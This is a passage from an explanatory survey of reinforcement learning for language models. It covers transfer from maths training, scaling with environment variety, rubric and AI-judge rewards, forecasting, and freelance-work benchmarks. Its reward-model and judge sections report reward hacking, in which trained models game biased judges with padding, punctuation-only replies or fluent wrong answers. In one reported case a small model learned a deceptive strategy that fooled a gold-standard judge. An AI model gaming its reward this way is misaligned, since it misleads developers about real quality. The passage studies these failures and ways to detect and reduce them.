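|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 14.3% | 33.1% | 25.9% | 28.4% |
| CodeContests (programming) | 21.0% | 23.6% | 24.4% | 21.0% |
| ACPBench (planning) | 54.3% | 66.1% | 69.3% | 65.0% |
| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 50.0% | 63.5% | 76.5% | 68.1% |
| ToolUse (calling software tools) | 30.9% | 22.7% | 43.3% | 52.6% |
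| IFEval (following instructions) | 66.2% | 59.6% | 69.3% | 68.1% |
| WildGuardTest (refusing harmful requests) | 74.0% | 66.3% | 77.1% | 75.9% |

Of the 14 benchmarks outside mathematics, Qwen improved on eight and Gemma on four. On eight of the 14, one model improved and the other got worse, though some of the changes were under a point.

Google had already tuned Gemma to follow instructions, while Qwen was a base model. Gemma's gains in mathematics were small, so there was little to transfer to other tasks. The two models ended about a point apart on ACPBench, so some of Qwen's gain may be improvement that Gemma had already received from instruction tuning.

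But the starting model can't explain every difference. Huan and colleagues used the same Qwen base model as the Berkeley run and nearly the same problems. Their RL model improved slightly on IFEval and by 5 points on HaluEval, while the Berkeley model lost almost 7 points on each. A developer therefore can't assume that RL on mathematics will preserve a general ability because it did in someone else's run.

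SFT on 40,000 solutions by Qwen3-32B again caused more forgetting than RL. Gemma got worse on all 14 benchmarks outside mathematics, and Qwen got worse on ten. But Qwen's AIME score reached 63.0%, nearly twice its score after RL. For a developer who needs only mathematics and has a strong model to copy, SFT was the better choice here. Adding 5,000 programming problems to Qwen's RL run raised its CodeContests score to 30.2% and its AIME score to 46.2%, but did not reverse its losses in tool use or instruction following.

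BoxNet, a planning puzzle that was not in the training data, is the clearest example of transfer improving a rare ability. Qwen's pass@1 rose from 3.8% to 9.9%, and its pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. Adding the programming problems raised its pass@1024 further, to 67%. Gemma's pass@1024 also rose, from 16% to 30%, but its pass@1 fell from 9.1% to 7.3%.

### A model of strategy selection

Cheng, Huang and colleagues explain these mixed results by separating the choice of a strategy from carrying it out. RL reduced the variety of strategies in Qwen's solutions but added some that the base model's samples lacked. In one programming question, the task was to find the smallest difference between two numbers at least a given distance apart in a list. The base model used three strategies in 16 attempts, and after RL all 16 attempts used one of them, binary search.

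Another question was about finding one pattern in a text near another. All 16 of the base model's attempts compared every pair of positions. After RL, 11 of 16 attempts used binary search, which is faster.

In their theory, training on a problem *x* changes the probability of each strategy *z* on a new problem *x′* as follows:

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(z \mid x') \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{old}}(z \mid x')\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(z \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(z \mid x)}\right)^{c}$$

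The fraction is the factor by which RL raised or lowered the strategy's probability on the training problem. The exponent *c* measures how similar the two problems look to the model. If *c* is zero, nothing carries over. With many training problems, the formula has one such factor for each.

Suppose a model tries algebra on half its attempts at a training problem and checks cases on the other half, and only algebra works. RL raises the share of algebra to 90%, a factor of 1.8, and lowers the share of checking cases to 10%, a factor of 0.2. On a new problem, the model starts with a 40% chance of using algebra and a 60% chance of checking cases. If *c* is 0.5, the new weights are 0.4 × √1.8 = 0.537 and 0.6 × √0.2 = 0.268, which scale to probabilities of 67% and 33%.

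If the model always carries out a strategy correctly, its success rate rises from 40% to 67% on a new problem that needs algebra, but falls from 60% to 33% on one that needs checking cases. The training and the similarity are the same in both cases, and only the required strategy differs. RL transfers well when the new task needs the strategies that training favoured. Two models with different initial habits can therefore respond differently to the same training.

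The theory also explains why models forget more under SFT. If three strategies solve the training problems equally often, RL keeps all three in the proportions the base model used, while SFT keeps only those the teacher demonstrated. A Qwen teacher's strategies are probably closer to a Qwen student's than to Gemma's, which would explain why Gemma forgot more.

The theory explains results better than it predicts them. It assumes a fixed list of strategies and a fixed measure of similarity. Cheng, Huang and colleagues also did not measure *c* between mathematics and the other benchmarks before training, so they could not have used the theory to predict that Gemma would gain at tool use and Qwen would lose. Some of the failures also have little to do with choosing a strategy. In one ToolUse example, Qwen made the correct call after RL, but then invented further conversation and repeated the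 call, which made the answer wrong.

### How predictable the gains are outside mathematics

Cheng, Huang and colleagues fitted scaling curves to Qwen's scores up to step 200, then trained it to step 350, nearly twice the compute. The mathematics scores and the overall average stayed close to the forecasts, but the forecasts for programming and planning were less reliable. Their experiment tests whether forecasts hold across subjects more stringently than the one by Khatri and colleagues, who tested their curves only on problems from the same collection as the training set.

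In the run trained on mathematics alone, planning scores rose almost as quickly as mathematics scores, and programming scores rose much more slowly. According to the straight-line fits, each tenfold increase in GPU-hours adds about 13 points on the 2024 AIME, 10 on the planning benchmark ACPBench and 3 on LiveCodeBench.

The fitted ceilings are far less certain. With programming problems in the training set, the ceiling on LiveCodeBench is 48.5% if compute is measured in GPU-hours and 38.0% if it is measured in training steps. On the 2024 AIME, the corresponding ceilings are 46.6% and 45.8%. For the run on mathematics alone, the fitted ceiling on LiveCodeBench is 100%, with half of the predicted gain still to come after more than a million GPU-hours. Such a fit mainly shows that the curve had not started to flatten.

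### Whether variety produces general ability

Amodei's comparison with GPT-1 and GPT-2 implies that narrow transfer results from narrow training. Mechanize's *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*, an essay from July 2025, makes the same argument in more detail. The company expected developers to move from a few environments to thousands, and predicted that the resulting models would adapt quickly to entirely new tasks. It compared building each RL task by hand to writing an entire pretraining corpus from scratch.

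The Guru study offers an early test, because two of its 17 benchmarks, IFEval and LiveBench, lay outside the six training subjects. Training produced large gains in those subjects but uneven gains on the two outside benchmarks. The 7-billion-parameter Guru model scored lower on both than General Reasoner, which was trained on a narrower set of subjects. At 32 billion parameters, the Guru model was level with the best rival on IFEval and 5.5 points ahead on LiveBench.

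The most thorough test from 2026, *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (He, Chen and colleagues), trained agents while separately varying the number of worlds (such as code repositories, apps or websites), tasks, and attempts at each task. It defined loss as the negative logarithm of the success rate. According to its fitted exponents, having ten times more worlds removes 64% of the loss above its floor, compared with 42% to 46% for ten times more tasks and 22% for ten times more attempts. With the number of software-engineering environments fixed at 64, spreading them over eight repositories instead of one raised success on unseen repositories from 18.0% to 26.1%.

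This supports part of the argument, since variety helped more than repetition in every setting they tried. But the unseen repositories still involved software-engineering tasks, so the result does not show that training an agent on code makes it better at other tasks, such as using websites. New worlds are also harder to obtain. He, Chen and colleagues calculate that buying new worlds is the best use of money until one costs about $40, and they think a repository with working tests plausibly costs more.

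Szot, Abnar and colleagues at Apple found a similar result in *Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis* (2026), using 849 models and 64 invented apps. As the budget grew, adding new tools and databases became more useful than adding new tasks, and the gains appeared on benchmarks with different tools. They trained with SFT rather than RL because running RL for every setting would have taken too much compute. *DIVE* (2026) suggests that RL may benefit even more from variety, since RL's lead over SFT on unfamiliar tools grew as the training covered more domains.

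Other results are weaker than the papers suggest. *Forge* (2026) calls it striking that training on ten kinds of optimisation problem generalised better than training on three, but the scores on unfamiliar tasks were 53.6 with ten kinds and 53.0 with three. *EnvFactory* (2026) reports diminishing returns because going from 50 to 75 environments helped more than going from 75 to 85. But the second step added only ten environments, compared with 25 in the first, so a smaller gain would be expected even without diminishing returns.

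*Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (2026) shows most directly that the kind of variety in training matters. Training a robot with one object in up to 16 scenes raised its success in unseen scenes by 31 to 36.5 points, depending on the method. The same training made the robot worse with unseen objects, although one of the two methods recovered as the number of scenes grew. When the robot trained on eight tasks, varying the scenes gave better results in new scenes, and varying the objects gave better results with new objects.

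The web gave GPT-2's developers nearly every kind of variety at once, but RL developers have to build each kind themselves, and the 2026 experiments suggest that a model generalises mainly along the lines they choose. In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), Beren Millidge, the technical chief of the AI company Zyphra, described a pessimistic outcome in which models become extremely good at everything people turn into a benchmark or an environment, but a lasting gap remains between those tasks and real work. He thought this unlikely because he already sees RL generalise in practice. The public tests are too small to settle whether he is right. The largest run by He, Chen and colleagues used about 500 environments, well short of the thousands that Mechanize had in mind.

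## Open-ended tasks graded by reward models, rubrics and AI judges

Much of what people ask language models to do, such as giving medical advice or writing a legal memo or a short story, can be done well in many different ways, and no program can check the results as Lean checks a proof. To use RL on these tasks, developers usually approximate quality with scores from a reward model or from an AI judge, a language model that grades answers.

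*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes the judge's score as a sum:

$$J = r_{\text{true}} + B + \varepsilon$$

Here $r_{\text{true}}$ is the real quality of the answer, $B$ is the judge's bias, such as a preference for long or flattering answers, and $\varepsilon$ is random noise. Noise mostly averages out over many rollouts, but bias does not, because RL reinforces whatever raises the total score. If adding 200 words raises the score as much as correcting an error and is easier, the model learns to add words. Weak software tests cause a similar problem, although they do involve running the program.

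### When the measured score keeps rising and quality falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the size of this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Paying people to grade enough answers would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. This "gold" model marked the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, and they trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then used RL to train a language model against one of the smaller reward models and tracked its score under both that model and the gold model.

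They measured the amount of training by how far the model had moved from its starting point, using the KL divergence. For a starting model $\pi_0$ and a trained model $\pi$, this is

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

where the sum runs over every possible answer $y$. Suppose a model gives each of two answers half the time, and RL changes the split to 90% and 10%. The divergence is 0.9 × ln 1.8 + 0.1 × ln 0.2, or about 0.37. Long answers allow far larger values, because small changes add up over many tokens.

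With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

where α and β are fitted constants and the starting model scores zero. The table uses invented constants, α = 0.6 and β = 0.2.

| *d* | KL divergence | True score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 9 | 1.14 |
| 7.4 | 55 | 1.48 |
| 10 | 100 | 1.39 |
| 15 | 225 | 0.88 |
| 20 | 400 | 0.02 |

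Meanwhile, the score from the reward model used in training kept rising, eventually in rough proportion to *d*, so a developer who saw only that score would have no reason to stop training.

The true score peaks at $d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and falls back to its starting level at *e* (about 2.7) times that distance, whatever the values of α and β. Larger reward models had a smaller β and nearly the same α. In the example, lowering β from 0.2 to 0.15 doubles the best true score to 3.0 and moves the peak from 7.4 to 20. More labelled pairs also helped, although the reward models learned almost nothing from fewer than about 2,000. Adding a KL divergence penalty to the reward, a common safeguard, worked no better than stopping earlier.

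Later research supports the rise and fall, though some details differ. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits methods that learn from people's preferences without a separate reward model. The formula predicted these methods' win rates, as judged by GPT-4, with half the error of a quadratic curve.

Gao and colleagues had found no clean law for the number of labelled pairs. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supplied one. They used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 pairs, and found that the best achievable gain is roughly proportional to

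$$\sqrt{\min(\ln M,\; K)}$$

where *M* is the number of pairs and *K* is the KL divergence the developer allows. The formula explains 97% to 99% of the variation in their results. It also implies steeply diminishing returns. Going from a thousand pairs to a million doubles ln *M*, so it raises the limit on the gain by only about 41%. They tested the law by picking the best of many answers and by reweighting the starting model's answers, and did not run RL.

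### Scoring a medical answer with a rubric

A reward model gives a single score without reasons, whereas a rubric splits quality into separate criteria that a judge can check one at a time. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used rubrics as the reward in RL on about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions. Language models wrote a rubric for each question from a reference answer.

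One question describes a 50-year-old man weighing 65 kilograms whose blood is dangerously acidic. It asks how much sodium bicarbonate he should receive in the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 units (milliequivalents), but the reference answer recommends about 150 at first, because correcting the acidity too fast is risky. The rubric has seven criteria. The weights here are the ones Gunjal and colleagues gave to each category in one version of their method:

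| Criterion | Category | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Applies the correct formula | Essential | 1.0 |
| Recommends about 150 units over four hours | Essential | 1.0 |
| Explains why the first correction is only partial | Important | 0.7 |
| Shows the steps that lead to 780 | Important | 0.7 |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | Important | 0.7 |
| Interprets the blood results as severe | Optional | 0.3 |
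| Does not leave out the risk of overcorrection | Pitfall | 0.9 |

The judge marks each criterion as met or not, and the reward is the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight, 5.3. Suppose one answer recommends 150 units, explains why and warns about the risk, but shows no calculation and ignores the patient's figures. It scores 2.6/5.3, or 0.49. Another answer correctly calculates 780 units from the patient's data but recommends giving them all at once. It scores 2.4/5.3, or 0.45. The risky answer gets nearly the same reward as the safe one, so the choice of weights matters a lot. GRPO then compares the rewards of 16 answers to the same question and updates the model as it would for math problems.

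In a second version, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives a single rating from 1 to 10, so nobody has to choose numerical weights. This worked better overall. Gunjal and colleagues compared it with other methods by training Qwen2.5-7B on 3,500 prompts from HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, and testing it on 1,000 others:

| Training method | HealthBench score |
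|---|---|
| SFT on expert answers | 20.4% |
| RL, judge gives a rating with no rubric | 23.9% |
| RL, judge compares the answer with a reference | 31.7% |
| RL, AI-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| RL, AI-written rubric based on a reference answer | 35.9% |
| RL, human-written rubric | 34.8% |

Using the rubric gained 12 points over a plain rating, but just showing the judge a reference answer gained almost 8. Much of the benefit therefore comes from expert knowledge, which someone still has to supply.

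HealthBench also favours rubrics because it grades answers with them. In the paper's main comparison, GPT-4o-mini both gave the training rewards and graded the medical test answers, so the trained model may have learned to write answers that this particular judge scores highly. GPQA Diamond mostly avoids this problem because its science questions are multiple-choice. There, the rubric's relative advantage over a plain rating was at most 7%, compared with up to 31% on HealthBench.

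In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models with up to 8 billion parameters on medical, legal and financial tasks, using 12 different judges for the rewards. Three stronger models that had taken no part in the training graded the results. Training with the open-weight judge Gemma 4 26B came within one point of training with the best judge on average, and achieved 95% of the available improvement. Grading 1,000 tasks with Gemma cost $0.45, compared with $133.20 for Claude Opus 4.6, one of the three final graders.

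The averages include some failures. A second method of choosing a judge, which put more weight on low cost, captured only 46% of the improvement on one version of the medical test. When Qwen3 8B judged its own answers, it ended up worse than before training. Plesner and colleagues could not afford to train with the three strongest judges, so their results do not show how much better a model might become with one of them.

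Even smaller judges can produce large gains in rubric scores. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a judge with 1.7 billion parameters raised a model's rubric score on the science questions from 0.232 to 0.643. A judge with 8 billion parameters, which wrote out its verdicts, raised it only to 0.594 and took 10.7 times as long. If a judge is easy to fool, gains like these may not reflect better answers.

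### How often judges get it wrong

Some AI judges accept answers with no content. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) tested judges on replies such as a single colon, and GPT-4o marked up to 35% of punctuation-only replies as correct. The researchers also trained judges to reject these replies, and those judges accepted almost none of them. But training against known tricks does not cover new ones that a model finds during RL.

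Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, studied this on school mathematics, where the true answers are known. The judges saw each solution without the correct answer, as they would on an open-ended task. These are the results for a model with half a billion parameters after 150 steps of RL, with three judges from the same Qwen2.5 family:

| Judge | Answers the judge accepts, before and after | Answers that are correct, before and after |
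|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 68%, 100% | 33%, 9% |
| 3 billion | 57%, 91% | 33%, 25% |
| 7 billion | 47%, 58% | 33%, 33% |

The larger judges were harder to fool, but even the largest did not help the model solve more problems. The model was probably too small to learn much, since it did not clearly improve even when Wang rewarded only correct answers. A 1.5-billion-parameter model improved by about 5 points with that reward, but not detectably with any of the judges. The wrong answers that fooled the judges were usually fluent. In one, every step was right except the last, which added 5, 8 and 28 to get 31 instead of 41.

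Size alone doesn't make a judge reliable. An 8-billion-parameter Llama judge accepted 60% of the smaller model's answers at first and 88% later, while the share of correct answers fell slightly.

Agents that operate a computer show the same gap. *SeekJudge* (2026) compares the verdicts of AI judges with a rule-based check of whether the agent completed its task. Training with one judge, CUAJudge, raised the success rate by 30.1 points according to the judge but only 5.1 according to the rules. Training with SeekJudge, the paper's own system, produced a smaller gain according to the judge (13.7 points) but a larger one according to the rules (9.5 points).

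### Stronger judges and incomplete rubrics

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated two causes of bad rewards, judges misapplying the rubric and rubrics leaving out something that matters. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, with either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger gpt-oss-120b as judge, and checked the results with a panel of three leading models.

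At regular intervals, the panel checked the criteria that the training judge had just begun to mark as met. With the weak judge, the share that the whole panel rejected rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science. The weak-judge medical run showed the same rise with models of 14 and 32 billion parameters.

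Both judges made the same kinds of mistake, but the weak judge made them about seven times as often. The judges gave full credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, assumed that an answer had made a point it only hinted at, or accepted a related idea in place of the right one. *MetaRubric* (2026) describes another mistake, in which a judge gives a high mark to an answer that offers empty assurances or general safety advice instead of the required content.

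On HealthBench, the model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, much as Gao and colleagues' work would suggest. The model trained with the strong judge was still improving when training ended. So judge quality matters a lot, at least when the test also uses a rubric.

Mahmoud and colleagues then had the panel compare answers from the medical model trained with the strong judge to answers from the same model before RL, with and without the rubric. The panel preferred the RL-trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the pre-RL model on 78.4% when it didn't. On a seven-point scale, the RL-trained model's answers were 1.07 points more complete but 0.85 points less accurate and 2.91 points less concise.

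The rubrics help explain this. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, held 90.2% of the weight, while criteria about avoiding errors or unwanted content held only 8.6%. Listing everything that could go wrong with an answer is much harder than listing what it should include. The model's answers became longer and made more factual claims, including more false ones. Similarly, Gunjal and colleagues found that removing every pitfall from their rubrics left the HealthBench score unchanged at 37.2%.

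The panel also consists of AI models, so its preference for the untrained model is not conclusive. But the reversal means that a higher rubric score, even from independent judges, is weak evidence that people would prefer the answers. This applies to the HealthBench gains in *Rubrics as Rewards* and *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*.

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared judges that reason before giving a verdict, a possible remedy for reward hacking, with judges that don't. Both kinds were trained to imitate gpt-oss-120b, which served as the gold standard. Judges without reasoning led to severe reward hacking at every size from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, and larger ones only delayed it. With reasoning judges, the gold-standard score kept rising along with the training score.

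It rose because the trained models had learned to deceive the gold-standard judge as well. One of them, based on Llama-3.1-8B, scored 89.6% on the creative-writing part of the Arena-Hard benchmark, which GPT-4.1 judges, placing it above DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5. Liu and colleagues read 100 of its outputs and found the same deceptive strategy throughout. Gao and colleagues had warned in 2022 that their law might break down once models could manipulate a reward model, which this fairly small model learned to do.

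Tests on a fixed set of answers did not reveal the difference between the judges. A 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning agreed with the gold standard slightly more often than a 4-billion-parameter judge with reasoning (87.8 against 85.9 out of 100), yet training with the two judges led to opposite results when measured by the gold standard. Plesner and colleagues also found that agreement did not reliably predict which judge trains the best model. RL moves the model towards unusual answers, and a test on ordinary answers is weak evidence of how a judge will score those.

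### Changing the judge during training

If the model keeps finding new weaknesses, the developer can keep repairing the judge. Gao and colleagues calculated how much this might help. If a developer divides a run of total distance *d* into *k* equal parts and trains a new reward model before each part, the final true score is $\beta d \ln k$ higher than after a single run. In the earlier example, a single run to *d* = 10 has a true score of 1.4, while two runs of 5 with a new reward model in between would reach 2.8. The calculation assumes that the constants stay the same and that the distances add up, and Gao and colleagues did not test it.

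Newer methods apply the same idea to rubrics. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes EvoRubrics, which trains the rubric writer together with the model, and Rubric-ARM, which alternates between training the rubric writer and the judge. MetaRubric revises its criteria in response to the model's answers. These methods can react to tricks that nobody foresaw, but if the rubric writer and the judge are language models with the same blind spots, fixing one will not reveal the flaws in the other.

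Another approach is to have a second model look for mistakes. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) trains one model to play two debaters in front of a weaker judge, which stays fixed during training. The questions have known answers, so the researchers can tell when the judge's verdicts become less accurate. This is a sound test of debate, though questions with one right answer are easier to argue about than the quality of an essay.

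*Judging the Judges* (2026) uses several judges at once as the reward and finds that the choice of judge affects the trained model even when the rubric stays the same. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes a study in which training on a mixture of checkable problems and rubric-graded questions beat training on either alone. In such a mixture, the model cannot earn the rewards for checkable problems by persuading a judge.

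A developer can also watch for the point at which training stops helping. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the probabilities a model gives to an answer with and without the rubric in its prompt. The two become more alike as the model learns to meet the criteria unprompted. In all four of their main runs, this similarity closely followed the panel's score and peaked within 100 steps of it. Measuring it does not require another judge, but it cannot detect a bad rubric, because it shows only how well the model has absorbed the rubric it was given.

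### Creative writing and the loss of variety

Cheng, Huang and colleagues found that RL narrows the range of strategies a model uses. This may not matter to someone who wants one correct answer to a mathematics problem. But variety is part of what makes a model good at fiction, because different readers who ask for a story do not want the same one, even if it would earn a high score.

According to *Narrative Flattening* (2026), Kirk and colleagues found in 2024 that RL from human feedback makes a model's output less varied than SFT does. West and Potts reported in 2025 that base models do better than their fully trained versions at tasks that need unpredictable output, including creative writing. Hamilton and Mimno traced the names, settings and professions that recur in AI-written stories to the preference data used after pretraining. People who compare answers tend to favour familiar text,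 and a reward model learns this preference from their choices.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising the average reward would reduce variety even if the data were unbiased. In the simplest form of RL, the push towards an answer is its probability multiplied by its reward minus the average reward. Suppose a model writes a good sea story 60% of the time, an equally good mountain story 20% of the time, and nonsense the other 20%. Good stories earn 1 and nonsense earns 0, so the average is 0.8. The push towards sea stories is 0.6 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.12, and towards mountain stories it is 0.2 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.04.

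Sea stories therefore become more common relative to mountain stories, even though both earn the same reward. Once the model no longer produces nonsense, every story earns the average reward and training stops changing the proportions, but nothing reverses the shift toward sea stories.

Some developers therefore include variety in the reward. *Creative Priming* (2026) describes a method that multiplies quality by diversity, so a very good but common story can get a lower reward than a fairly good but unusual one. For example, a common story with scores of 0.9 for quality and 0.2 for diversity gets 0.18, while an unusual one with scores of 0.7 and 0.6 gets 0.42. But rewarding an unusual story makes it more common. *Creative Priming* avoids this by leaving the model that writes the stories unchanged and training a second model to give it a different starting idea each time.

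### Forecasting, where the answer arrives late

Forecasting has the opposite problem, because nobody can grade a prediction about next month's election until the election is over. The answer is then exact, and persuasive writing can't change the grade.

The usual score is the Brier score, $(p - o)^2$, where *p* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) notes that a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. If an event has a 70% chance, a forecast of 70% scores 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21 on average, while a forecast of 100% scores 0.30.

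Any single outcome is still partly luck, so a model needs many questions to learn from. GRPO can make this worse. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, and GRPO compares forecasts of 80% and 90%. The 80% forecast has the lower average squared error, 0.22 against 0.25. But GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, so with two attempts the one that scores better always gets an advantage of +1 and the other −1, however close their scores are. The 90% forecast scores better whenever the event happens, so training favors it more often and makes the model overconfident. A developer can prevent this by leaving out the division.

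The main obstacle is the delay before outcomes are known. A model that learned only from live 90-day questions would get about four rounds of feedback a year. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) avoids the wait by training on past news events, with forecasts made 7 to 90 days ahead. It compares five scoring formulas. Training on the Brier score was best for separating events that happened from those that did not, while training on a logarithmic score gave the most accurate probabilities.

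*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) generates training questions from daily news, so the supply grows as news is published. The risk is that the outcome already appears in the model's pretraining data or search results. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) therefore recommends testing on questions that are not resolved until after training. The survey also reports that RL enabled a 14-billion-parameter model to match the published accuracy of larger leading models, with better-calibrated probabilities.

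*FutureWorld* (2026) instead trains on live questions about future events and bases the reward on what actually happens, so a model cannot raise its reward through flattery, as it could with an AI judge. Over eight days of daily training, accuracy on a fixed set of 500 questions generally rose, but that period is too short to show where the gains would level off.

### The missing compute curve

ScaleRL and later studies plot score against compute for RL with verifiable rewards. No such plot seems to be public for rubric rewards or AI judges. Gao and colleagues plotted true quality against KL divergence, and Aouad and colleagues added the number of labelled pairs as a variable. Meta plotted Muse Spark's scores against RL steps but did not say which kinds of reward it used.

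In Gao and colleagues' experiments without a penalty, KL divergence grew approximately with the square of the number of steps, so its square root, *d*, grew in proportion to steps. If every step takes the same compute, the true score would return to its starting level at roughly 2.7 times the compute at which it peaked. On the logarithmic compute axis used for ScaleRL, that fall would span less than half the width of a tenfold increase. A developer who found that a small run worked well and then increased compute tenfold could lose everything the small run had gained.

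The formula predicts that a model trained for 2.25 times as long as the best run loses 57% of its gain, but the model in Mahmoud and colleagues' weak-judge run lost only 25%. They used a different algorithm and measured quality differently, so the conversion is only a guide. It still suggests that a curve levelling off at a single fitted ceiling, as in ScaleRL, is the wrong shape for these tasks when the judge is weak, because quality can fall after the peak.

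Running the judge also takes compute, and the amount varies widely. Liu and colleagues used as many GPUs to run their reasoning judges as to train the model. Plesner and colleagues calculated that Gemma 4 26B could grade 96,000 rollouts in about 14 GPU-hours. To plot a fair scaling curve for open-ended tasks, researchers would have to include this compute and have the results graded by people, or at least by judges unrelated to the one used in training.

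### Freelance projects graded by people

The Remote Labor Index consists of 240 real projects worth $144,000 in total, collected from 358 freelancers, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. Human graders compare the AI agent's work with what a paid professional delivered, and the score is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good.

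The best agent scored 2.5%, or 6 of 240 projects, when the index came out in October 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 4.17% for the next leader, Claude Opus 4.6, and then 15.8% for Claude Fable 5 in July 2026. In November 2026, Anthropic announced scores of 41.3%, or about 99 projects, for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Agents have therefore improved very quickly at open-ended work, on a test they cannot pass by deceiving an AI judge.

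Like the contest results in mathematics and programming, these scores do not isolate RL's contribution, because pretraining may have changed as well. The Center for AI Safety also gave the three models it tested in July stronger harnesses, meaning the software around the models, and Anthropic ran Fable 5.2 at high effort, which uses more inference compute.

Even if RL produced most of the gain, the rewards may not have come from rubrics or judges. Many freelance projects involve writing code or handling files, which a program can partly check, and skills learned on such tasks may carry over to the rest of a project. To measure what judged rewards add, a developer would have to train one copy of a model with them and another without, give both the same tools and inference compute, and have people grade their work.
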